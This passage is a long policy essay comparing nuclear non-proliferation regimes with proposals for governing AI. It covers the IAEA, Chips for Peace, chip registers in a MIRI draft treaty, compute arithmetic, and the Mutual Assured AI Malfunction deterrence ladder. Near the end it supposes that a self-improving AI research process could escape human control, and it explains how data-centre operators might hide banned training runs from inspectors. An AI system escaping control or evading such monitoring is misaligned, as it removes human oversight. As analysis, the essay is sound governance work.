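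The five countries that can veto UN Security Council action are the same five that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA doesn't inspect their arsenals. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against treating the agency as proof that great powers will accept invasive inspection, because it has mostly inspected weaker states. An AI agency built the same way would have the least power over the United States and China, which lead in AI and could each veto any Council action against themselves.

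### The record since 1970

In 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. According to Asterisk, he listed China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel, and expected many more to follow as bombs got cheaper. President Kennedy warned the same year that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

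By 1973 only China and Israel had joined the original four. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Pakistan and North Korea, neither of them among McNamara's eight, also built bombs, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Of the roughly 190 countries that have joined the treaty, only North Korea later built a bomb.

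This is a much better result than people expected in 1963, but the treaty isn't the only reason for it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which were among the countries that most wanted a bomb, never joined, so the treaty didn't bind them. American protection might have kept West Germany and Japan from building bombs even without the treaty. Three cases show how the system can fail.

Iraq had joined the treaty early on, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had also been secretly working on enriching uranium with magnets, the method used at Oak Ridge in 1945. Some of this work took place at a research centre they had been inspecting. The American consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors wouldn't recognise a factory that used a new method, but inspectors there had missed a decades-old method that most experts thought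 nobody would use again.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a country reports on everything from its uranium mines to its research and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. About 140 countries have one in force.

In North Korea, the inspectors did notice in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and threatened to leave the treaty, then agreed the next year to freeze its programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions over its nuclear programme until after the test.

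An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA still found Iran in compliance after the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and that Iran began to reduce its compliance only as American sanctions intensified. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from weapons grade. On 12 June the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, the United States joined in nine days later, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

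Inspectors missed the Iraqi programme, but in North Korea and Iran the main problem was what other governments did with the information, and better inspection would not have solved that. Iran also claimed throughout that its enrichment was peaceful. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that most proliferation crises have centred on disagreements about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. In her view, governments had to negotiate that line, although people sometimes say that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear one.

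### Who wants an IAEA for AI

The idea of an IAEA for AI predates ChatGPT. In *AI for Peace*, Roberts (2019) called for the United States to apply the lessons of the IAEA and the NPT to military AI. The idea became well known in May 2023, when Sam Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate. That month, he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

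The proposed authority would cover any project above some level of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their systems. Individual countries would still decide questions such as what an AI may say. This "IAEA for AI" would have much more power than the IAEA itself, which cannot stop a country from switching on a reactor.

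A few weeks later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported an agency inspired by the IAEA, but pointed out that only member states could create it. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis suggested dividing the work among three bodies: a joint research centre modelled on CERN, an agency like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects, and something like the United Nations to decide how people should use the results.

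*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more limited role for the agency. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems, which is closer to what the real IAEA does.

Altman's call in February 2026 for a coordinating body was vaguer than the 2023 proposal for inspections and audits. The Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026) that Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Council on 23 September. The Council was a fitting audience because it would have to enforce the findings of any agency modelled closely on the IAEA.

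No IAEA for AI exists yet. Röhrlich points out that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that AI will get a single agency and expects several overlapping institutions instead. Many of the scholars Hatz reviewed advise against copying any existing body. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, reject the whole nuclear framework for AI.

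### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, modelled his plan on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states that accept its rules. Members would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate frontier AI at home, to common standards that cover only catastrophic risks.
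2. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
3. They would work together to keep high-risk AI away from non-members, mainly by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing.

A central organisation would set the standards, much as the IAEA publishes safety standards, and each government would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts and the other members would check compliance. Models without dangerous capabilities would remain a domestic matter.

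The plan has a better way to enforce its rules than the NPT does. A country that broke them could lose its membership in the club and its supply of frontier chips and models without a Security Council vote. O'Keefe thought this threat was credible because the United States and its allies accounted for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips.

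The threat works only while that dominance lasts. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, a country that leaves the club could buy chips from China. O'Keefe acknowledges this and leaves open whether China should be a member. He also expects the plan to work best if private companies do most of the AI development, because governments may be less strict with their own military projects.

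Countries seem willing to join an American-led framework for the sake of AI. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same one within 48 hours of each other in January. But that framework is mostly about securing supplies of chips and minerals, so joining it isn't evidence that a country would accept O'Keefe's first commitment, to regulate AI at home.

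### NPT+ and the alternatives

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three ways governments could deliberately control military uses of advanced AI:

- **NPT+.** A few great powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, and compensate everyone else for going without.
- **Verifiable limits.** All countries, including the great powers, accept limits on what they develop, and inspectors or other governments check.
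- **International monopoly.** One organisation controls the most advanced AI, as in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

They find NPT+ the easiest to set up, because it protects the great powers' position. It also requires less intrusion, since goods are easier to track across borders than inside a country whose government controls them. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did. A great power can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about whether others are obeying.

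Such a bargain would be hard to maintain, though. Companies want to sell to the excluded countries, and great powers are tempted to ignore violations by their allies. These pressures grow as the danger seems to fade. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced strict export controls with the voluntary Wassenaar Arrangement.

NPT+ also does nothing to stop the great powers from racing each other. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limit their arsenals because extra bombs had become worth little to them. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if each more capable AI system is worth a new risk, a small club is not enough, because its members will keep taking risks until one goes wrong.

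Verifiable limits would deal with this, and several AI proposals call for them, even some that invoke the NPT. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to safe applications. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names the NPT and the IAEA among its models, but would block training runs above a set size anywhere in the world. An equivalent nuclear treaty would have stopped the American and Soviet programmes too.

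Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of great powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The great powers banned biological weapons in 1972, but they already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. They also limited missile defences that year, but the United States withdrew from the agreement once the technology began to look workable.

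This is a serious warning, but the claim is hard to disprove. Whenever a ban has worked, someone can say afterwards that the weapon wasn't very useful or that another would do the same job. The claim also compares AI with weapons that governments could control once they had built them. A government that believed it could not control a superintelligence would have a reason not to build one, and no government had that reason to forgo the hydrogen bomb.

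An international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than verifiable limits would, but it might reduce national sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it's too early to say which of the three options is most feasible.

Whether nuclear governance is a good model for AI depends partly on how expensive dangerous AI is. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks a nuclear-style system could suit AI that is dangerous, needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. He suggests genetic engineering is a better model if dangerous AI is cheap and accessible. Training a frontier model is expensive but running a copy costs far less, so a non-proliferation club might work only until somebody steals or publishes the weights.

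### Lessons from other agencies

Few people who call for an IAEA for AI consider what other arms control bodies do differently. Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA with four other arrangements:

| Arrangement | How members check on each other | Who decides | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | International inspectors | 35-country Board, then the Security Council | Iran's secret sites, exposed in 2002 |
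| START treaties on nuclear arsenals | The United States and Russia inspect each other | Both, by consensus | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | International inspectors, including surprise visits | 41-country council | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports | Members exchange information | All members, by consensus | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |
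| Biological Weapons Convention | Members report on themselves | Members, by consultation | A secret Soviet programme with over 50,000 staff |

Their main lesson is that an agreement needs strong inspections. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran from 1973 to 1991, and other countries learned its extent only from defectors. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest instead that governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections because they thought cheating wouldn't threaten their security. If so, the convention lacks inspections partly because the great powers placed little value on the weapons. Requiring inspections might have kept some governments from signing, and the same could happen with AI, which they value highly.

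An AI agency might copy the chemical weapons organisation's rule that any member can demand a surprise inspection of another with as little as 12 hours' warning. The accused country can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's council can stop the inspection. However, no member has ever used this power. In Syria, the organisation's inspectors did their work, but Russia then used its veto in the Security Council.

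Wasil and colleagues think an AI agreement between only the United States and China could avoid the deadlock of large consensus bodies, but it would be vulnerable to any quarrel between the two. Russia suspended its last START treaty with the United States in 2023 because of Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Such treaties can also take a long time to negotiate. The first START agreement followed nine years of intermittent talks, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

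### What countries would get for holding back

Under NPT+, countries that gave up having their own advanced AI could use it over the internet, through an interface that leaves the model weights with the owner. They might also receive economic aid and military protection. The benefits O'Keefe proposes for poorer members of his club include subsidised access to frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local experts, and cash. He wants those countries to choose what they receive. Countries that stayed out of the club would get nothing and would have trouble buying chips.

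The United States has a strategic reason to share the benefits of AI. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends offering other countries useful AI applications so that they are less eager to have frontier computing power of their own.

O'Keefe warns that a country might take the benefits and then leave. Suppose membership is worth B to a country, and it would keep a fraction k of that value if it left. Leaving would also allow it to pursue its own advanced AI, worth A. It does better to stay when

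**B > kB + A, or B > A/(1 − k)**

Suppose a club shares AI benefits with a state in return for restraint, and the state would gain A by breaking the agreement, not counting any benefits it kept. If it would keep none, the benefits only have to be worth more than A to deter it. If it would keep 80% of their value, because the club had given it chips and model weights, they have to be worth more than five times A. The club can therefore get more restraint by providing access it can withdraw than by handing over the chips and weights.

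India, which never joined the NPT, showed the nuclear powers that civilian nuclear aid can help a country build a bomb. It made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. A government that lends other countries access to a technology can later switch it off, which makes the benefits safer to offer but much less attractive to a country that wants to be independent.

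### Did the bargain need mutual vulnerability?

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND argued in 2025 that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Hatz's summary, they contrast this with the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve American dominance. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean and see that they would benefit from restraint.

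A shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from third countries may matter more to reaching agreement than equal vulnerability. The Soviet Union rejected international control when it had no bomb and accepted the NPT once it could destroy the United States, which is consistent with the vulnerability explanation. But by then Stalin was dead, and the new treaty let the Soviet Union keep its weapons. Both superpowers also feared a West German bomb. The IAEA began in 1957 with Soviet support, when the American arsenal was still far larger.

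That would be somewhat better news for AI, since the American and Chinese governments both have reason to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. But each also wants other countries to use its AI, which gives it a reason to spread the technology. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, says the Trump administration cancelled a rule in May 2025 that would have restricted exports of advanced AI chips to many countries. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation. That July, China proposed a world AI organisation of its own.

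In a January 2026 brief, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that nuclear cooperation among the United States, Russia and China has collapsed in recent years, although all three would still benefit from it. If they can't maintain even that cooperation, a new bargain about AI will be harder to reach.

### The charge that it entrenches the strong

Critics have objected to the NPT from the start because it permanently divides the world into countries that may have the bomb and countries that may not. An Indian foreign minister called this "nuclear apartheid". The nuclear-armed countries have also been slow to keep their side of the bargain, and O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in poorer countries feel the IAEA's aid programmes have fallen short. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that NPT+ would probably make a similar division unavoidable for AI.

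They reply that AI has already left small countries dependent on large ones, even without a treaty, and that guaranteed access would at least give the small ones a share of the benefits. The NPT's defenders can add that weak countries gain a great deal when their neighbours don't have nuclear weapons.

This is a good defence of the NPT but a weaker one of a similar bargain for AI. Giving up the bomb doesn't stop a country from being as rich as Japan, because bombs produce nothing. But a country without advanced AI might fall further behind every year in medicine, industry and science, so it would need far more compensation for going without. If its economy runs on the same chips that train dangerous models, Emery-Xu and colleagues think it may be impossible to restrict those chips at all.

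The history of the NPT suggests one way to protect the weaker side. The treaty had a 25-year term, so in 1995 the countries without bombs could have refused to renew it. They agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for a promised ban on nuclear tests. That gave up their best means of pressure, and the United States, which signed the test ban in 1996, has never ratified it. An AI treaty could lapse every few years unless the countries that had renounced advanced AI voted to renew it. This would make the treaty less stable, but the stronger countries would have to deliver the benefits they had promised.

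## Counting chips as inspectors count uranium

Governments that signed an AI treaty like the NPT would need a way to check that the others were complying. The IAEA checks compliance with the NPT mostly by tracking uranium and plutonium. Several proposals for governing AI would track chips in much the same way.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons has to tell the IAEA about nearly every place that holds nuclear material, apart from mines and some waste sites. Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors check them with a simple sum called a material balance:

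**unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80. It should have 520 left. If it has only 517, somebody may have taken 3 kilograms, or the material may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors check the closing stock. Much of the work is basic. Inspectors count cans, tip them to judge their weight, hold radiation detectors against them and send samples to a laboratory. They also compare the building with its floor plan, during and after construction. To avoid recounting everything on each visit, they seal containers and leave cameras running. If the seals and recordings show that nobody has touched the material, the last count still holds. The agency has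 more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place.

Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they take random samples. Imagine a store with 1,000 cans of plutonium, from which somebody has removed 8 kilograms by taking 160 grams from each of 50 cans. If inspectors carefully measure n cans at random, the chance that they find at least one of the 50 is about

**1 − 0.95ⁿ**

which reaches 90% at 45 cans and 95% at 58. The IAEA aims for a chance in this range for the most sensitive material. A thief who took 2 kilograms from each of four cans would probably escape this test, because a sample of 45 has only a 17% chance of including one of the four. But a quick weighing of every can would catch him, so inspectors use both methods.

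The 8 kilograms in this example is what the IAEA calls a significant quantity of plutonium, roughly the amount a country needs for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Critics think a competent designer could build a bomb with between an eighth and a half of these amounts.

Inspectors also have to notice a theft before the thief can finish a bomb, so they visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how much work it would take to make the material usable in a weapon. They also make some visits at random times. Critics say these intervals are out of date too, because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than the machines the agency had in mind when it set them.

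Material accounting works least well at very large plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting also can't reveal a plant that the country never declared. To find undeclared plants, the IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, and it can follow up these tips in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol. Even there the work is slow. In its report for 2021, the agency said it was still evaluating whether 60 of 132 such countries had undeclared material or activities.

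### What nuclear inspectors managed, and how long it took

Baker studied these methods to find out whether countries could verify a treaty on AI. Baker looked at three kinds of agreement (non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and bans on nuclear tests) and found that the strongest inspection system of each kind had no known major failure. As far as anyone knew in 2023, no country had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared plant under full IAEA safeguards. Countries that wanted to cheat, such as Iraq, Libya and Syria, built secret plants.

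The strong verification systems all replaced weaker ones over many years. Full safeguards date from the early 1970s, but the Additional Protocol did not come until about 25 years later. In 1972 the Soviet Union rejected inspections as espionage, so its first arms limits with the United States relied on satellites. Fifteen years later the two countries signed a treaty that let each send 30 monitors to live beside a missile factory on the other's territory.

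One change was that negotiators found ways to protect secrets. Host countries escort inspectors, examine their equipment, and keep warheads under soft covers while inspectors count them. According to an IAEA report that Baker quotes, there had been no substantiated leak of information that countries gave the agency.

Baker concludes that countries could manage the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on large-scale AI training if engineers developed affordable ways to check what a chip has been doing without exposing its owner's data, and if governments set up a limited inspection system early and expanded it later. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on nuclear verification in 2022.

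This is reasonable, but the clean record of the strongest inspection systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone has tried to cheat them. Baker found only one country, Iran, that had pursued a weapons programme with an Additional Protocol in force. Governments also accepted nuclear inspections after frightening events, including the Cuban missile crisis, and Baker expects them to accept less inspection for AI as long as they consider it a lower priority. If an AI treaty took 15 to 25 years to develop good inspections, they might come too late.

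### Why chips look like fissile material

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy and hide, while compute comes from physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governments to concentrate on compute. Governments can detect large amounts of it, keep people from getting it and measure how much somebody has, and only a few companies make the best chips.

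Uranium and plutonium share these features to some extent, but a closer comparison is mixed:

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at a distance | Radiation and stray particles can give them away, but a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide | Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 chips; below 1,000 it gets difficult |
| Supply | Many countries have ore, but few can enrich it | Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only ASML makes the machines TSMC needs |
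| Consumption in use | A reactor uses up uranium-235 but makes plutonium | None: the same chips can train one model after another |
| Shelf life | Thousands to millions of years | A few years |
| Civilian demand | Mostly power stations, with some research and medicine | Businesses, universities, hospitals and ordinary users |

Chips are easier to control than uranium in two of these respects. Their supply chain is narrower, and a hidden stockpile of chips loses its value much sooner than one of plutonium. Chips are also easier to count because they come in whole units with serial numbers. An inspector who finds 9,990 chips where the register lists 10,000 knows that ten are missing and that the gap isn't a weighing error.

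It is much harder to find out what a chip is being used for. A laboratory can measure whether uranium has been enriched to 90%, which makes it suitable for a bomb whatever its owner says. A chip training a forbidden model is physically identical to one translating a document. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a related problem with the models themselves. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but no comparable test can detect that an AI system will do harm. Researchers are trying to infer a model's intentions from its internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

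People who want to count chips avoid this problem by regulating the amount of computation instead of the model's behaviour. This works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of computation. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that computation is an imperfect measure of danger, because algorithms improve and a small specialised model may be dangerous. They also warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power, and they would not regulate small-scale computing.

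### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They want to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

Its limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

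- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. So would more than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that already existed.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

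To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of these chips with their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, could take part without signing, much as it lets the IAEA inspect its reactors without belonging to the NPT.

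In the declared buildings, inspectors would use guards and cameras, and would measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the operator's declared jobs and compare the results, much as uranium inspectors take random cans to the laboratory. Another method is connecting the chips with slow cables. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so slow connections would let a company keep serving its customers but not train large models. Where no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

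The draft has a serious weakness in its rules for suspected secret sites. Inspecting an undeclared site would require the agreement of every member of the executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, the accused country can't refuse. The United States and China would still have their satellites and spies, and a refusal would itself look suspicious, but the two countries that matter most could easily avoid the most useful kind of inspection.

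### From operations to chips and days

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer gets half of this in practice, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one chip does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The number of days it takes to reach the ban is

**days = 10²⁴ / (number of chips × 8.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 11,700 / number of chips**

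A banned training run therefore takes about 11,700 chip-days, which is the closest thing the draft has to a significant quantity. The last column shows how soon after the treaty began Scher and colleagues would expect authorities to have registered all groups of each size:

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
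| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule is well chosen because authorities would find all but the very largest groups of chips just before those chips could finish a banned run. A site with 100,000 chips would be almost impossible to hide anyway, since the chips alone would use 70 megawatts.

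By the same arithmetic, 390 chips could complete a banned run between visits if inspectors came once a month. Occasional visits are often sufficient for uranium but would not be for chips, so the draft requires continuous monitoring.

Inspectors would also face the same problem at large data centres as at large plutonium plants, where a small diversion is hard to detect in a large total. In a month, 10,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days, of which a banned run would take about 4%. An operator could hide it by running the chips at 52% of capacity and reporting 50%. With 100,000 chips, the difference would be a tenth as large. Measuring electricity use would probably not be precise enough to reveal the difference, so inspectors would have to rely on slow cables, reruns and better monitoring equipment.

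### Algorithms that need fewer chips

A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did decades ago, but researchers keep finding ways to train AI models with less computation. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues still use an estimate from 2024, according to which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After t years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need

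**10²⁴ / 3ᵗ**

After four years that is about 1.2 × 10²², or 144 chip-days. A group of 16 chips, small enough to remain undeclared, could do in nine days what used to take two years. To keep the original protection, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to a fifth of one chip, which would mean inspecting home computers.

Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

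Scher and colleagues accept all this, so they would also ban research on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to train a model across many small sites. They think this is feasible because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers.

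Scher and colleagues are right that the limits on chips would not last long without a research ban. But inspectors are much better at counting objects than at finding out what people are thinking about. Szilard's limited success in keeping nuclear research secret is also discouraging. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might make progress unnoticed. A treaty that depends on the research ban is therefore much harder to verify than one that depends only on limiting chips.

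AI models might also do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so companies could keep running them. Models have improved a lot since then. If today's models can do useful AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for as well as what people train. Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures.

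### Weights that anyone can copy

Building a second uranium bomb takes about another 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but a company can copy a trained model for almost nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or 58,000 chip-days on H100s. OpenAI published the weights, so anyone with a single H100 can run the model.

Chip controls have to work before somebody trains a dangerous model. If they fail once and its weights get out, counting chips can limit how many copies people run but can't remove the model. Nuclear safeguards tolerate failure better, since they were still useful after the fifth country, or the ninth, acquired nuclear weapons.

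Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 whose training had already used more computation than their draft treaty would allow. Many of these are free to download, and the draft doesn't try to recall them. Instead, it would ban further training above 10²³ operations to stop people from improving them. But 10²³ operations take only about 1,170 chip-days, which 16 undeclared chips could provide in 73 days. The chip limit therefore protects much better against training a banned model from scratch than against substantially modifying an existing one.

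This is a strong argument for setting limits early, as Scher and colleagues say. It also means their scheme protects people only from models more dangerous than those already in circulation, and the longer governments wait, the more capable the models in circulation will be.

### Chips already sold

Companies have sold many AI chips without recording where each would end up. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. Some other plans would monitor only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon greatly outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. Even 100,000 smuggled H100s in one place could reach the treaty's limit in three hours.

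Inspectors would look for old chips by checking sales records, electricity use and satellite pictures, and by interviewing people who build and maintain data centres. They might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody had secretly turned one into a data centre. These methods should find the big sites, but a group of 1,000 chips uses only about 0.7 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial district. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful at that size and power monitoring as useless. They expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips.

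Small hidden groups of chips matter less if they can't work together. If somebody learned to train a model efficiently across 1,000 groups of 16 chips, they could use all 16,000 to finish a banned run in less than a day. The draft therefore also bans research into training models efficiently across separate groups.

Old chips also carry less evidence of their past use than nuclear material does. Samples showed that North Korea had given a false account of its plutonium, but a chip keeps no such trace of the models it has trained. Inspectors who found a hidden data centre might therefore never learn what its owners had done there.

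One proposal is to build monitoring into the chips, so that they report their location or cannot be used in a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a version secure against a government would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress more than a year later. They hope engineers could add it to existing chips within another year or two, but only if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, they would rely on on-site inspectors.

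Governments could instead destroy the chips and close the factories. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries much longer to respond than the few days or weeks it takes to train a model on existing chips. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also deprive people of the AI services they already use.

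## Deterrence between rival states

Deterrence can restrain rival states without the consent that inspections require, because each side fears what the other would do. Fear of retaliation helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from using nuclear weapons on each other, and some strategists think fear of sabotage could keep today's great powers from racing to superintelligence.

### What mutual assured destruction requires

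Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), two countries can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither can gain by attacking first. In 1968 US defence secretary McNamara wanted the missiles that survived a Soviet attack to be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

Deterrence works only if enough weapons survive an attack to retaliate. Having many weapons helps, since an attack that destroys 95% of 1,000 missiles still leaves 50. Hiding the weapons helps more. From 1960, the United States kept nuclear missiles on submarines that the Soviet Union had little hope of finding all at once.

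A country also has to know whether it has been attacked and who did it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the sensors. A government that knows its submarines are safe can wait to confirm an attack before it responds.

Finally, the attacker has to believe the threat. Retaliation saves nobody once the missiles have landed, so a leader might not order it. The threat is even harder to believe if the attack is small or falls on an ally. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls that Henry Kissinger, later secretary of state, argued in 1957 that the threat of all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because it carried such a high risk of Armageddon. The United States later adopted "flexible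 response", which gave it smaller nuclear options.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a country that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

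The bid Hendrycks and colleagues worry about most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. Rivals would have reason to stop it because they would be at that country's mercy if it kept control of the resulting AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control. In November 2026, Wang similarly wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

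The rivals' possible responses form a ladder:

1. **Espionage.** Agents read developers' messages and break into their phones and offices.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with the training data or the model weights, or hackers make chips fail more often, so that the finished model is disappointing.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
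4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or bombs hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. **Wider conflict.** The attacker hits many data centres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

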